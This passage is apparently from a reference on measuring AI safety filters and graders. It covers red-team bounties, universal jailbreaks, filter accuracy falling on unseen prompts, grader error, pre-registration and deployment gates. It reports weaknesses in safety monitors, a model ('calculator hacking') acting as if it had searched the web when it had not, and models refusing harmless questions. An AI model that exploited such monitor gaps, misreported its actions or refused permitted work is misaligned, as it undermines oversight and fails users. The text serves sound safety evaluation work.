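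The demo differed from a real attack in two ways that made it easier for attackers. An automated grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the filter.

Bounties reach only people who choose to take part, and the most capable attackers may not be among them. Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on their two-stage system, and no participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Recruiting more participants like those in the bounty would have given a more precise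 estimate of what they can do, but might never have revealed what the experts could do.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the paper's final system, which is not the one in the footnote, and found no universal jailbreak. The experience with the two-stage system is a reason to interpret this result cautiously.

### Prompts the filter has not seen before

Developers may train a filter on public test prompts, or on text that closely resembles them, and the filter then does better on those prompts than on new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared filters on 1,300 public prompts and on 145 new ones that its author wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter from Alibaba, was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%.

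| Filter | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Sampling error can't explain the 57-point fall in Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy. With 145 new prompts, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 27% to 42% (calculated for this reference). Qwen3Guard-8B also dropped from first on the public prompts to fifth on the new ones among the nine filters with published results on both sets.

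However, these figures mix two kinds of success, blocking harmful prompts and allowing benign ones. About 38% of the public prompts were benign, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a filter that allows almost everything scores higher on the public set. This accounts for the whole fall in LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy. It blocked 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B did get much worse at catching harmful prompts. It blocked 90% to 91% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. (These figures are calculated for this reference from the published totals, which don't show how many of the ten benign new prompts each filter allowed.)

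The paper suggests that public test prompts may have been in the filters' training data, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. A filter may also have learned the typical style of public prompts without being trained on those prompts. The author wrote many of the new prompts to be hard to recognise as harmful. The 33.8% therefore shows that the public result doesn't carry over to every kind of attack, but it isn't an estimate of the filter's accuracy in real use.

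Beyer and colleagues recommend separate prompt sets for training and testing, and propose that the makers of test suites release new prompts regularly, for example every quarter. The test should also use the same settings as the real service. When the guardrail study gave ShieldGemma-2B the same prompts in seven instruction formats, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point.

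### How test prompts differ from real traffic

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. On average, the test prompts had a similarity of 0.19 to each other and about 0.055 to the real queries. A simpler method based on the words in each prompt gave 0.18 and 0.057.

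The difference confirms that these test prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, so they can't show how a filter treats ordinary users. Part of the difference is probably due to the variety of real queries, because a very diverse collection has a low average similarity to almost anything, including itself. The high similarity among test prompts also suggests that many of them overlap in what they test.

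A test set used to estimate the miss rate should resemble real attacks, and Kaur did not measure whether AdvBench does. AdvBench could differ greatly from ordinary conversation and still be close to what attackers send, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test suites.

A confidence bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose a clean test result shows that a filter misses less than 1% of attacks of the kinds tested, but 20% of real attacks are of other kinds. If the filter missed all of those, its overall miss rate could be almost 21% (calculated for this reference). Testing more prompts of the same kinds would lower the 1% bound but provide no information about the other 20%.

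### Errors by the grader

People can't read every answer in a large test, so developers usually rely on a language model to grade them. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. If the true rate of harmful answers is r, the grader will on average report

sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

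Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. If 1% of answers are harmful, it flags 2.9% of answers as harmful, because it wrongly flags 2% of the much more numerous harmless ones. If a new filter halves the true rate to 0.5%, the flagged rate falls only to 2.5%. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 15,000 prompts per version instead of 3,679 (figures calculated for this reference). Grading more answers makes the 2.9% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true 1%.

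If sensitivity and specificity are known, the developer can reverse the calculation:

r = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders and estimates the two error rates from a set of answers that people have also labelled.

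*SARSteer* (2025), which describes a defence for models that take audio input, gives real numbers for such a correction. People and a grader separately labelled the same 500 answers.

| | Grader: harmless | Grader: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| People: harmless | 271 | 43 |
| People: harmful | 3 | 183 |

The grader labelled as harmful 183 of the 186 answers that people labelled harmful, a sensitivity of 98.4%, and labelled as harmless 271 of the other 314, a specificity of 86.3%. Overall, it labelled 45.2% of the answers harmful, while people labelled 37.2% harmful. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous.

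If the same grader reported a rate of 15% in a new test, the correction would give

(0.150 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) = 0.013 / 0.847,

or about 1.5%. But the specificity is itself an estimate from 314 answers. Lee and colleagues' formula for the confidence interval includes this uncertainty, and here the interval runs from zero to about 5.5%, even if the new test has an unlimited number of answers (calculated for this reference). Only more human labels would narrow it. When harm is rare, labels on harmless answers are the most useful, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible.

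For very rare failures, the correction needs an impractical number of labels. If a grader wrongly flags about 1% of harmless answers, estimating that rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 human labels. Having people read everything the grader flags is much easier. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags about 109 answers, and people can pick out the nine that are harmful (calculated for this reference).

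That removes the false alarms but doesn't reveal the harmful answers the grader missed. If the developer read 300 of the unflagged answers and found none harmful, the rest could still include about 100 harmful ones (calculated for this reference). The developer can measure the grader's sensitivity with less effort on answers already known to be harmful, such as some from an unprotected model. This works only if the grader recognises them about as well as the harmful answers that get past the filter.

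### When a grader's error rates change

The correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates in the new test as on the human-labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing the estimated error rates for a different model depends on this assumption. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

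A grader's error rate can vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated grading system with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The system matched the labels on 89.0% of attempts, but it missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. If it reported a 10% attack success rate in both fields and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be about 15% in biology and 11% in cybersecurity (calculated for this reference). The labellers were experts in red-teaming but not in these subjects, so their labels may also contain errors.

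Attacks and defences can also change a grader's errors, because they change the style of the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a widely used grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Some attacks seemed successful mainly because they made many attempts, which gave the grader more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

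The paper also concludes, from tests on these answers, that other graders do only slightly better than a coin flip on average. This probably overstates how unreliable graders are in general, because the dataset includes only answers that one grader had already judged harmful, so it contains few easy refusals. For the same reason, the data can't show how many harmful answers that grader missed.

Other graders make the opposite error and miss successful jailbreaks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that small graders, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, could understate the jailbreak success rate more than twentyfold. On one set of answers they reported a rate of 0.0%, although larger graders and people found many successes. When most of the answers are refusals, a grader can miss many successes and still have high overall agreement with human labels.

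Two graders can also agree on most answers and still report quite different rates. Larsen had two models grade the same 35,005 answers, and they gave the same label to 89.1%. Yet one labelled 1,955 answers as full compliance and the other 2,915, or 49% more (calculated for this reference). Beyer and colleagues compared two common graders on 5.27 million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check the grader by hand on about 100 examples. That would reveal a badly wrong grader, but not small differences in its error rates.

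Some graders give identical answers different labels. Larsen looked at prompts to which a model gave the same answer five times at temperature zero. For one model, the grader's labels were mixed on 9 of 154 such prompts, so at least 9 of that model's 81 apparent changes of behaviour at temperature zero came from the grader.

Grader errors matter most when a test finds no failures. If a grader labels none of 299 independent answers harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it reports harm is 1%. The bound on the true rate of harmful answers is about 1.5% if the grader catches 67% of them, as in the biology tests, and 5% if it catches only 20% (calculated for this reference). *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied automated grading of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled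 some of the data.

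## Fixing the success criteria before the test

Even a large test with a reliable grader can mislead if the developer decides how to judge the results after seeing them. A filter test involves many choices, and some combination of them will often produce a pass. Testers can limit this problem through *pre-registration*, which means making a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, measures, sample size, analysis and success criteria before anyone sees the data.

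The problem can arise without dishonesty. A developer who has worked on a filter for months expects it to pass, so a failure looks like a fault in the test. They search for the fault, find a plausible one and correct it, but they wouldn't have searched if the filter had passed.

### How a failed test can become a success

At least seven choices can change the verdict if the developer makes them after seeing the results.

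| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt set | The filter fails on AdvBench and passes on HarmBench, and the developer reports only HarmBench. |
| Grader | The developer replaces a grader that counts partial answers as harmful with one that doesn't. |
| Threshold | The developer lowers the threshold until the filter catches the test prompts, then reports the miss rate on those prompts. |
| Exclusions | The developer removes a missed prompt because it was "ambiguous". |
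| Subgroup | The filter fails overall, and the developer reports that it passed on prompts in English. |
| Stopping time | The developer keeps adding prompts until the result is significant. |
| Retesting | The developer repeats a failed test with new prompts and reports only the repeat. |

Excluding a single prompt can change the result of a test. If a filter misses one of 300 harmful prompts, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1.6%. If the developer removes that prompt, the filter has no misses on the remaining 299, and the bound falls to just under 1% (calculated for this reference).

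Each extra chance to pass also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a filter's true miss rate is exactly at the limit, so a test at the 5% level wrongly passes it one time in twenty. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports success when the filter passes any of them, the probability of a false pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 14 tests it is more than half. Five analyses of the same answers, for example with five different graders, raise the probability less because their results are correlated. If the test statistics have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the probability is about 17% (calculated for this reference).

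Checking the data as they accumulate and stopping once the result is significant, called *optional stopping*, has a similar effect. Suppose a developer compares two equally good filters after every 1,000 prompts, up to 5,000, and stops as soon as a two-sided p-value falls below 0.05. The chance that at least one of the five looks is significant is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. With ten looks it is about 19%, and a developer who never stops testing will eventually get a significant result. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five planned looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Wald's sequential test, which is designed for continuous monitoring, also avoids the problem.

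Retesting is harder to rule out, because a developer who has improved a filter has a good reason to test it again. But if the changes made no difference, the retest only gives the filter another chance to pass. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, sets a total error budget in advance. Every confirmatory audit uses up part of the budget, even if it is never finished. Otherwise a developer could abandon a test that was going badly and save that part of the budget for another. If a filter's developer divided a 5% budget equally among five possible tests, each test of a 1% limit would need 459 prompts without a failure instead of 299 (calculated for this reference).

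### A small example from a published test

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether averaging two classifiers' scores would catch more attacks than using either classifier alone. They disclosed that they chose the weights to minimise the attack success rate on the test set, then reported the attack success rate on the same set. A single classifier had no weight to tune, so the comparison slightly favoured the combinations.

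The effect on their main result was probably small. For the best combination, a probe with a small language-model classifier, they found equal weights did almost as well as tuned ones. Their final system used weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and the main evidence for it came from new red-teaming and a shadow deployment.

Choosing the filter with the best result can understate its miss rate more when the options are more varied. Suppose a developer tests five filters on 1,000 separate prompts each, and each filter truly misses 1%. The lowest of the five observed miss rates will average about 0.65% (calculated for this report). The developer can remove this bias by testing the chosen filter again on new prompts.

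Cunningham and colleagues also counted only red-team queries from participants whose messages the classifier had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. The rule is sensible, but a different cutoff would have changed the number of queries, and so every vulnerability rate in the paper. Nothing suggests that they picked the cutoff to improve a comparison, but readers could have ruled that out if they had registered it before the campaigns.

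### What to record

A pre-registration for a filter test should state:

- the exact system, including the filter's version and threshold, the protected model and its settings
- the claim under test, and whether it concerns the filter alone or the whole system
- the source of the prompts, how testers will sample them, how many they will use and the smallest difference that number can detect
- the grader, its instructions and how people will check its labels
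- which results the testers will exclude, and how they will count timeouts, empty answers and unreadable output
- the statistical analysis, including the confidence level, the number of comparisons and how to average across categories
- when testing will stop, and when a retest is allowed
- the pass mark, and what the developer will do after each possible outcome

Seemingly minor details of the success criteria can decide the result. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested rules for cutting short a model's reasoning on three benchmarks, with 100, eight and six problems. It fixed in advance that every combination of model, benchmark and random seed would count equally. If every problem had counted equally instead, a rule that worked only on the largest benchmark could have passed. Similarly, in a test with 1,000 prompts about fraud and 50 about biological weapons, a filter that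 worked only on fraud could pass if every prompt counted equally.

Kaur recommends that developers register harm categories, detectable rates, sampling and decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy a filter. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting on AI evaluations, goes further and asks for a publicly verifiable plan written before the evaluation is built. Such a plan would also prevent a developer from testing prompts on the filter and keeping only the ones it catches.

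A registration can fix the analysis, the pass mark and the consequences of each result. A developer who fixes only the analysis can't switch graders, but can still choose a pass mark that the result happens to meet. Fixing the pass mark as well prevents this, but the developer could still release a filter that failed, or call an inconclusive result a partial success. To prevent that, the developer has to write down in advance what will follow from a pass, a failure and an inconclusive result.

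Before its experiment, the machine-learning study *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) paired every possible outcome with a written claim. All three criteria in its first stage failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* set three pass marks and committed to reporting any mark that no rule met. No rule met the most conservative mark, and the paper reports that as a finding.

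The record also needs a date that outsiders can trust. Testers often publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* kept its hash in the project's own repository and acknowledges that it did not deposit the plan with an outside registry. A developer who controls the repository could rewrite its history. An external timestamp prevents backdating, but the developer could still timestamp several plans and reveal only the one that fits the results. A public registry makes this harder because other people can see every plan. *Located but Not Releasable* used an MD5 hash. A newer type such as SHA-256 is safer because it is possible to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

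### Mahato's biology safeguard studies

A series of studies of biology assistants is one of the most detailed examples of a registered filter test. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, placed several filters behind commercial language models. If a model refused a question itself, the filter never ran. Otherwise the filter could allow the answer, add a warning, remove parts of it or refuse. Mahato counted everything except allowing the answer as an intervention.

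The first study was exploratory, because Mahato defined the analysis after inspecting the results and used them to develop measures and hypotheses. The study also showed that the number of comparisons has to be fixed before the test. When Mahato reanalysed one filter as part of a larger group, the stricter correction for multiple comparisons raised the filter's threshold from 0.35 to 0.75, and its *selectivity* fell from 57.4 to 27.7 percentage points. Selectivity is the share of sensitive questions on which the system intervenes minus the share of matched harmless questions on which it does.

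For the second study, Mahato froze the full plan, and an external authority timestamped it on August 6, 2026. The study combined two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three filters, which made six configurations. A configuration would pass if it met three conditions:

- at least 95% of the planned results were available
- the upper confidence bound on interventions in legitimate biology tasks was at most 20%
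- the lower confidence bound on selectivity was above zero

The study as a whole would succeed if at least two of the six configurations passed. One pass would count as partial confirmation and none as non-confirmation. The study would count as incomplete if any configuration was incomplete.

Mahato used the data to choose each filter's threshold, but accounted for this in the plan. The procedure tried 22 thresholds on 106 legitimate tasks and used another 107 for testing. It divided the 5% error allowance for the upper bound on the intervention rate by 132, the number of combinations of threshold and configuration. If a filter intervened on none of the 106 tasks, the corrected upper bound would be 7.2%, compared with 2.8% for a single threshold chosen in advance (calculated for this reference).

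Two configurations passed, so the study met its own success criterion. Both used Opus 4.5, one with a filter that used a Gemini model as a moderator and the other with a *lexical* filter, which scores wording and formatting with fixed rules.

Mahato then examined where the selectivity came from. Opus had refused all 47 sensitive questions and 21 of the 47 matched harmless ones, giving a selectivity of 55.3 points before either filter ran. The lexical filter added nothing to this figure. The Gemini moderator lowered it by 4.3 points because some of its outputs did not follow the required format and, under the plan, counted as interventions on harmless questions. No sensitive question reached a filter, so the test could not show whether either filter would block one.

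A filter that did nothing would therefore have passed. Mahato had registered a criterion for the whole system, which met it, but that result couldn't show whether the filter was useful. Mahato left the registered verdict in place and labelled the explanation as an analysis made after seeing the outcomes. Without the registration, Mahato could easily have announced two successful filters or quietly changed the rule.

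The choice of harmless questions also affected the result. The 20% limit applied to LAB-Bench, a set of ordinary biology research tasks on which the two passing configurations rarely intervened. But they intervened on 48.9% and 44.7% of the harmless questions that matched the sensitive ones.

The third study applied the 20% limit to such matched questions. Mahato tested both passing configurations, unchanged, on 104 new pairs of harmless and adversarial questions, again with a timestamped plan. This time both configurations had to pass.

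| | Opus 4.5 with Gemini moderator | Opus 4.5 with lexical filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Second study** | | |
| Upper bound on interventions in LAB-Bench tasks | 14.3% | 12.8% |
| Selectivity (lower bound) | 51.1 (34.0) points | 55.3 (38.3) points |
| Selectivity from Opus's own refusals | 55.3 points | 55.3 points |
| Verdict | Pass | Pass |
| **Third study** | | |
| Interventions on matched harmless questions (upper bound) | 40.4% (51.8%) | 29.8% (40.9%) |
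| Selectivity (lower bound) | 48.1 (35.6) points | 61.5 (51.0) points |
| Selectivity from Opus's own refusals | 58.7 points | 58.7 points |
| Verdict | Fail | Fail |

Both configurations failed because they blocked too many harmless questions. Opus alone refused 31 of the 104 (29.8%), so no filter placed behind it could have met the limit. The Gemini moderator intervened on 11 more, all because of malformed output. The lexical filter stopped three of the 12 adversarial questions that Opus had let through and blocked no additional harmless ones, but three cases are too few to establish that it helps (one-sided p = 0.125, calculated for this reference).

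The 104 pairs came from a dataset expanded from only 30 handwritten questions, and Mahato could not trace which pairs came from the same question. These bounds therefore probably understate the uncertainty. The failure on harmless questions is still clear, because even the observed rates were well above 20%.

A fourth study was supposed to test the same filters behind a model from a different company. Mahato froze the plan on August 12, 2026 and named GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The service returned a model-not-found error. The plan didn't allow Mahato to replace the model, so the study ended as incomplete, with no results.

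This strictness prevents a researcher from trying several replacement models and keeping the one with the best results. It may seem excessive here, since the model's absence had nothing to do with how well the filters worked. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, named a replacement model in its registration in case one of the planned models proved unsuitable. With a similar rule, Mahato could have completed the replication without being free to choose the replacement.

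The final two studies concerned automated graders. An intervention doesn't show what information is left in the answer, so Mahato wanted graders to check. Before the test, Mahato set the requirement that a grader judge the direction of an edit correctly at least 90% of the time overall and at least 80% on its worst criterion. In a test with 7,200 judgments, three families of graders were right only 36.1% to 59.4% of the time overall. As the plan required, Mahato made no claims about whether the filters removed dangerous content. The last study examined why the graders had failed, but did not make such a claim possible.

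### Gringras's study of scaffolds

A *scaffold* is software that wraps a model and controls how it works through a task, for example by splitting the task into steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change how safe a model appears. It ran six models on four safety benchmarks, with direct prompting and with each of three scaffolds. Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules, statistical model and equivalence margin before collecting data.

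The study analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 observations it collected. The map-reduce scaffold has a model break a question into parts, answer them separately and combine the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The other two scaffolds, including a multi-agent one in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer, each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the registered equivalence margin of two points.

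Gringras also examined how much the conclusions depended on analytic choices. The registration listed 29 of these choices. The main check varied three of them in 18 combinations, and map-reduce had a significant effect in all 18. A broader, exploratory check varied nine choices in 384 combinations. In 74.2% of those, the multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety, although the main analysis had found a small but significant decline. A researcher who was free to choose the analysis after the test could have reported either result.

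The choice of grader also mattered. Gringras used a language model to judge refusals instead of the common method of searching the answers for keywords such as "I can't". The paper reports that using keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's account of an earlier version of the study, reports that the data contradicted three of Gringras's five registered predictions about the direction of an effect. For example, Gringras expected the multi-agent scaffold to make models refuse more harmless requests, but it made them refuse fewer. Gringras credits the registration with preventing a quiet rearrangement of these results.

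However, the study departed from its plan in several ways. Gringras added a sixth model after registering five, and replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler one. The original questions about *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user, turned out to measure factual recall. Gringras replaced them through an addendum after some data collection had begun, and kept the old questions as a control. A registered follow-up was supposed to use new questions but reused 600 from the main study, so Gringras reported its results only as descriptive. The original plan is public, so readers can weigh these changes.

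The exclusions also changed some figures. Gringras found that the 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed them under the registered exclusion rules. The share of non-sycophantic answers under direct prompting then rose from 29.2% to 33.8%. By this report's calculation, the rise was almost entirely because Gemini's share had been only 6.0%. The estimate for map-reduce stayed at 7.3 points. An exclusion of this size would look suspicious if Gringras had chosen the rule after seeing its effect.

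Registration did not prevent programming errors. A fault in the code that extracted answers produced a false gap of 48 points. Gringras found the fault by reading the raw answers next to their scores. In one of Mahato's side studies, the analysis code marked a configuration as complete although too many results were missing. Mahato kept the original output, corrected the code and marked the study incomplete. A registered plan makes such corrections easier to judge.

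### A registered forecast at OpenAI

Registration can also show that a method works less well than its developers hoped. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.4 write the next answer. They froze their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the production data they had set aside.

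Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that forecasts from their simulation would be more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, it did better on eight. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results might have used that subgroup to present the method as a success. Williams and colleagues instead report the subgroup result as a description, alongside the registered result. It may well reflect a real strength, but confirming that would require a new test.

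A second registered hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast better than OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts, had weak support (p = 0.047, from nine kinds of misbehavior). The predictions used a method that the researchers updated after GPT-5.4's release but before inspecting the outcomes, so the update did not let them fit the forecasts to the results.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

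Gringras calls pre-registration almost nonexistent in AI safety evaluation, so there are too few registered filter tests to compare with unregistered ones. Medicine and psychology have longer records of pre-registration.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs or dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. After the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, researchers had to declare their main outcome before the trial. Previously, they could more easily measure several outcomes and emphasise one that had improved.

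The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over the period, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a further benefit, and researchers may already have found the most effective treatments. Kaplan and Irvin did check two other possible causes, and found that the share of trials using a placebo hadn't changed and that industry sponsorship was unrelated to whether a trial found a benefit.

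In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary articles in the field. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect data. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary articles.

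A registered report fixes the analysis in advance and removes the journal's reason to prefer positive results, so the gap combines the effects of flexible analysis and selective publication. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier ideas, and many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies that people already doubted. These differences probably explain part of the gap. Still, a 96% success rate for first hypotheses across a literature is hard to believe, because even studies of true hypotheses rarely have 96% power.

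The evidence from both fields is observational, and neither field tests software. The main mechanism should still apply, because filter developers have similar choices and often a stronger commercial interest in the result. Developers can also withhold a failed internal test, much as researchers can leave a failed study unpublished. Registering a plan privately doesn't prevent this unless someone outside the company knows the plan exists.

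### Objections

A pre-registered plan for a red-team campaign can state who takes part, how long they have, what information they get and what counts as success, while leaving them free to try any attack. Attackers adapt, so a plan that also fixes the attacks in March may test the wrong ones by June.

If the rules have to change, the developer can add a dated amendment before collecting the data it affects. *Located but Not Releasable* follows this practice. *No Task Fails Every Time* issued a second version of its plan after a review found five choices the first version had left open, including the minimum number of cases needed to report a miss rate. It finished the plan before contacting any of the models reserved for the final test.

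Amending a pre-registration can't make results from before and after a change comparable. Between campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and half of the forbidden questions, and gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria. Even if they had registered these changes, a fair comparison would have required testing the older filter again under the new rules.

Critics can also argue that a public plan helps people game the test. A developer who knows the prompts can train the filter on them, and an attacker who reads the plan can see which kinds of harm nobody tested. Keeping the prompts secret answers much of this objection. The developer can seal the plan by publishing its hash before the test and the document afterwards, so that outsiders can confirm that the plan hasn't changed. An independent evaluator can hold the prompts, and Kaur likewise recommends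 that independent bodies maintain test sets under controlled access. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* has the evaluator keep the final scores hidden until the registered procedure has selected which result to submit.

The pass mark can usually be public. Knowing that the limit is 1% doesn't help a developer catch attacks they haven't seen, although it may tempt them to stop improving a filter once it barely passes.

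A more serious objection is that the worst failures are often found through open-ended exploration, so a team that only carries out its plan could miss them. Gringras set out to study scaffolds and found by accident that the answer format matters more. When models answered the same questions freely instead of choosing from a list, measured safety was 4.8 points higher on a bias benchmark and 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy benchmark. Gringras scored the two formats with different methods and attributes the gaps to measurement rather than a change in the models' underlying safety. Mahato discovered the role of the model's own refusals only by looking beyond the registered measure.

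Pre-registration allows exploration, but it requires researchers to label it and to test what they find on new data. *No Task Fails Every Time* tested two Claude models outside its main plan, reported the results in full and left them out of every confirmatory total. In the October 2026 version of the paper, Gringras labels the format experiment exploratory because the idea came from the main study's results, even though the design was frozen before the data came in.

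A developer can act on a dangerous discovery without waiting for a confirmatory test. If a red-teamer finds a reproducible way to get detailed weapons instructions, that alone can justify withholding the filter. The confirmatory test is necessary for claims about rates, such as how often the failure occurs or whether a repair has made it rarer.

Williams and colleagues combine both kinds of work in one procedure. They first run an open-ended automated audit on the simulated conversations. They then add any new behavior to the list they track, and fix the grading instructions for each behavior before estimating how often it will occur. Applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the audit would have revealed "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

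## Turning test results into a decision to deploy

A *deployment gate* is a rule that makes release depend on stated test results. The results it should require depend on the decision. A test result that justifies adding a filter to a service that already runs without one may not justify releasing a dangerous model that would be unacceptable without the filter.

### Where the burden of proof lies

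Suppose a developer collects 200 harmful prompts that a model answers without a filter, and a new filter catches 186 of them. The filter's *detection rate* (100% minus the miss rate) is 93% in this test, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 89.3% (calculated for this reference).

If the model is already in use without a filter, harmful answers are reaching people now. Blocking either 89% or 93% of them would be a large improvement, so the developer hardly needs to know which figure is closer to the truth. The null hypothesis about harm is that the filter stops nothing, and these data easily reject it. The developer still has to use a non-inferiority test to show that the filter doesn't block too many legitimate users.

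If the model is unreleased and would be dangerous without the filter, the null hypothesis is that the filter misses more than the developer can accept. If the limit is 10% misses, catching 186 of 200 test cases isn't enough to reject that hypothesis.

| | Adding a filter to a service in use | Releasing a model that depends on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Situation if nothing changes | People keep getting harmful answers | Nobody can use the model |
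| Null hypothesis about harm | The filter stops nothing | The filter misses more than the limit |
| Null hypothesis about legitimate users | The filter blocks too many | The filter blocks too many |
| Default after an inconclusive result | Keep the service as it is, or add the filter provisionally and keep testing | Withhold the model, or test further |

A small test can be enough for the first decision, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100 in a million requests would get a harmful answer without the filter, and the filter also flagged 7 of 2,000 benign requests in testing. At the observed rates, it would stop 93 harmful answers per million requests and block about 3,500 legitimate requests. Adding it is worthwhile if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding 38 wrongful refusals. If both true rates are at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, the figure rises to 74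 (calculated for this reference). These results are already enough for a developer who would accept a thousand refusals to prevent one harmful answer to add the filter, and for one who would accept only ten to reject it.

A new filter that replaces an old one could let more harm through, so the developer has to show that its miss rate exceeds the old filter's by no more than a set margin. The same applies if the developer plans to relax another safeguard, such as the model's own refusals, once the filter is running.

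Releasing a dangerous model before adding a filter can also shift the burden of proof, because the developer can then describe almost any filter as an improvement on having none. To prevent this, the developer can decide before release whether the model needs a filter, and apply the stricter rule if it does.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, sends inconclusive results to manual review instead of blocking deployment automatically, because teams may accept such results with human oversight. This is sensible for ordinary software updates. But when a model's safety depends on its filter, a reviewer under pressure to release could turn every inconclusive result into a pass, unless the rule specifies what further evidence the reviewer needs.

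### Building a gate step by step

Suppose a developer requires a filter to catch at least 90% of harmful prompts and to flag at most 0.5% of benign ones. The developer first chooses the filter's threshold on development data, then freezes it. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether AI agents are reliable enough to deploy, does the same, and selects a threshold that beats the required success rate by five percentage points on that data because performance often drops on new cases. It then calculates an exact one-sided 95% lower bound from 375 held-out cases, using only the ones the system handled without human review.

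The developer then tests the frozen filter on new prompts and compares the confidence bound, not the observed rate, with the limit.

| Result | Observed rate | One-sided 95% bound (calculated for this reference) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 930 of 1,000 harmful prompts caught | 93% | at least 91.5% | met |
| 186 of 200 harmful prompts caught | 93% | at least 89.3% | inconclusive |
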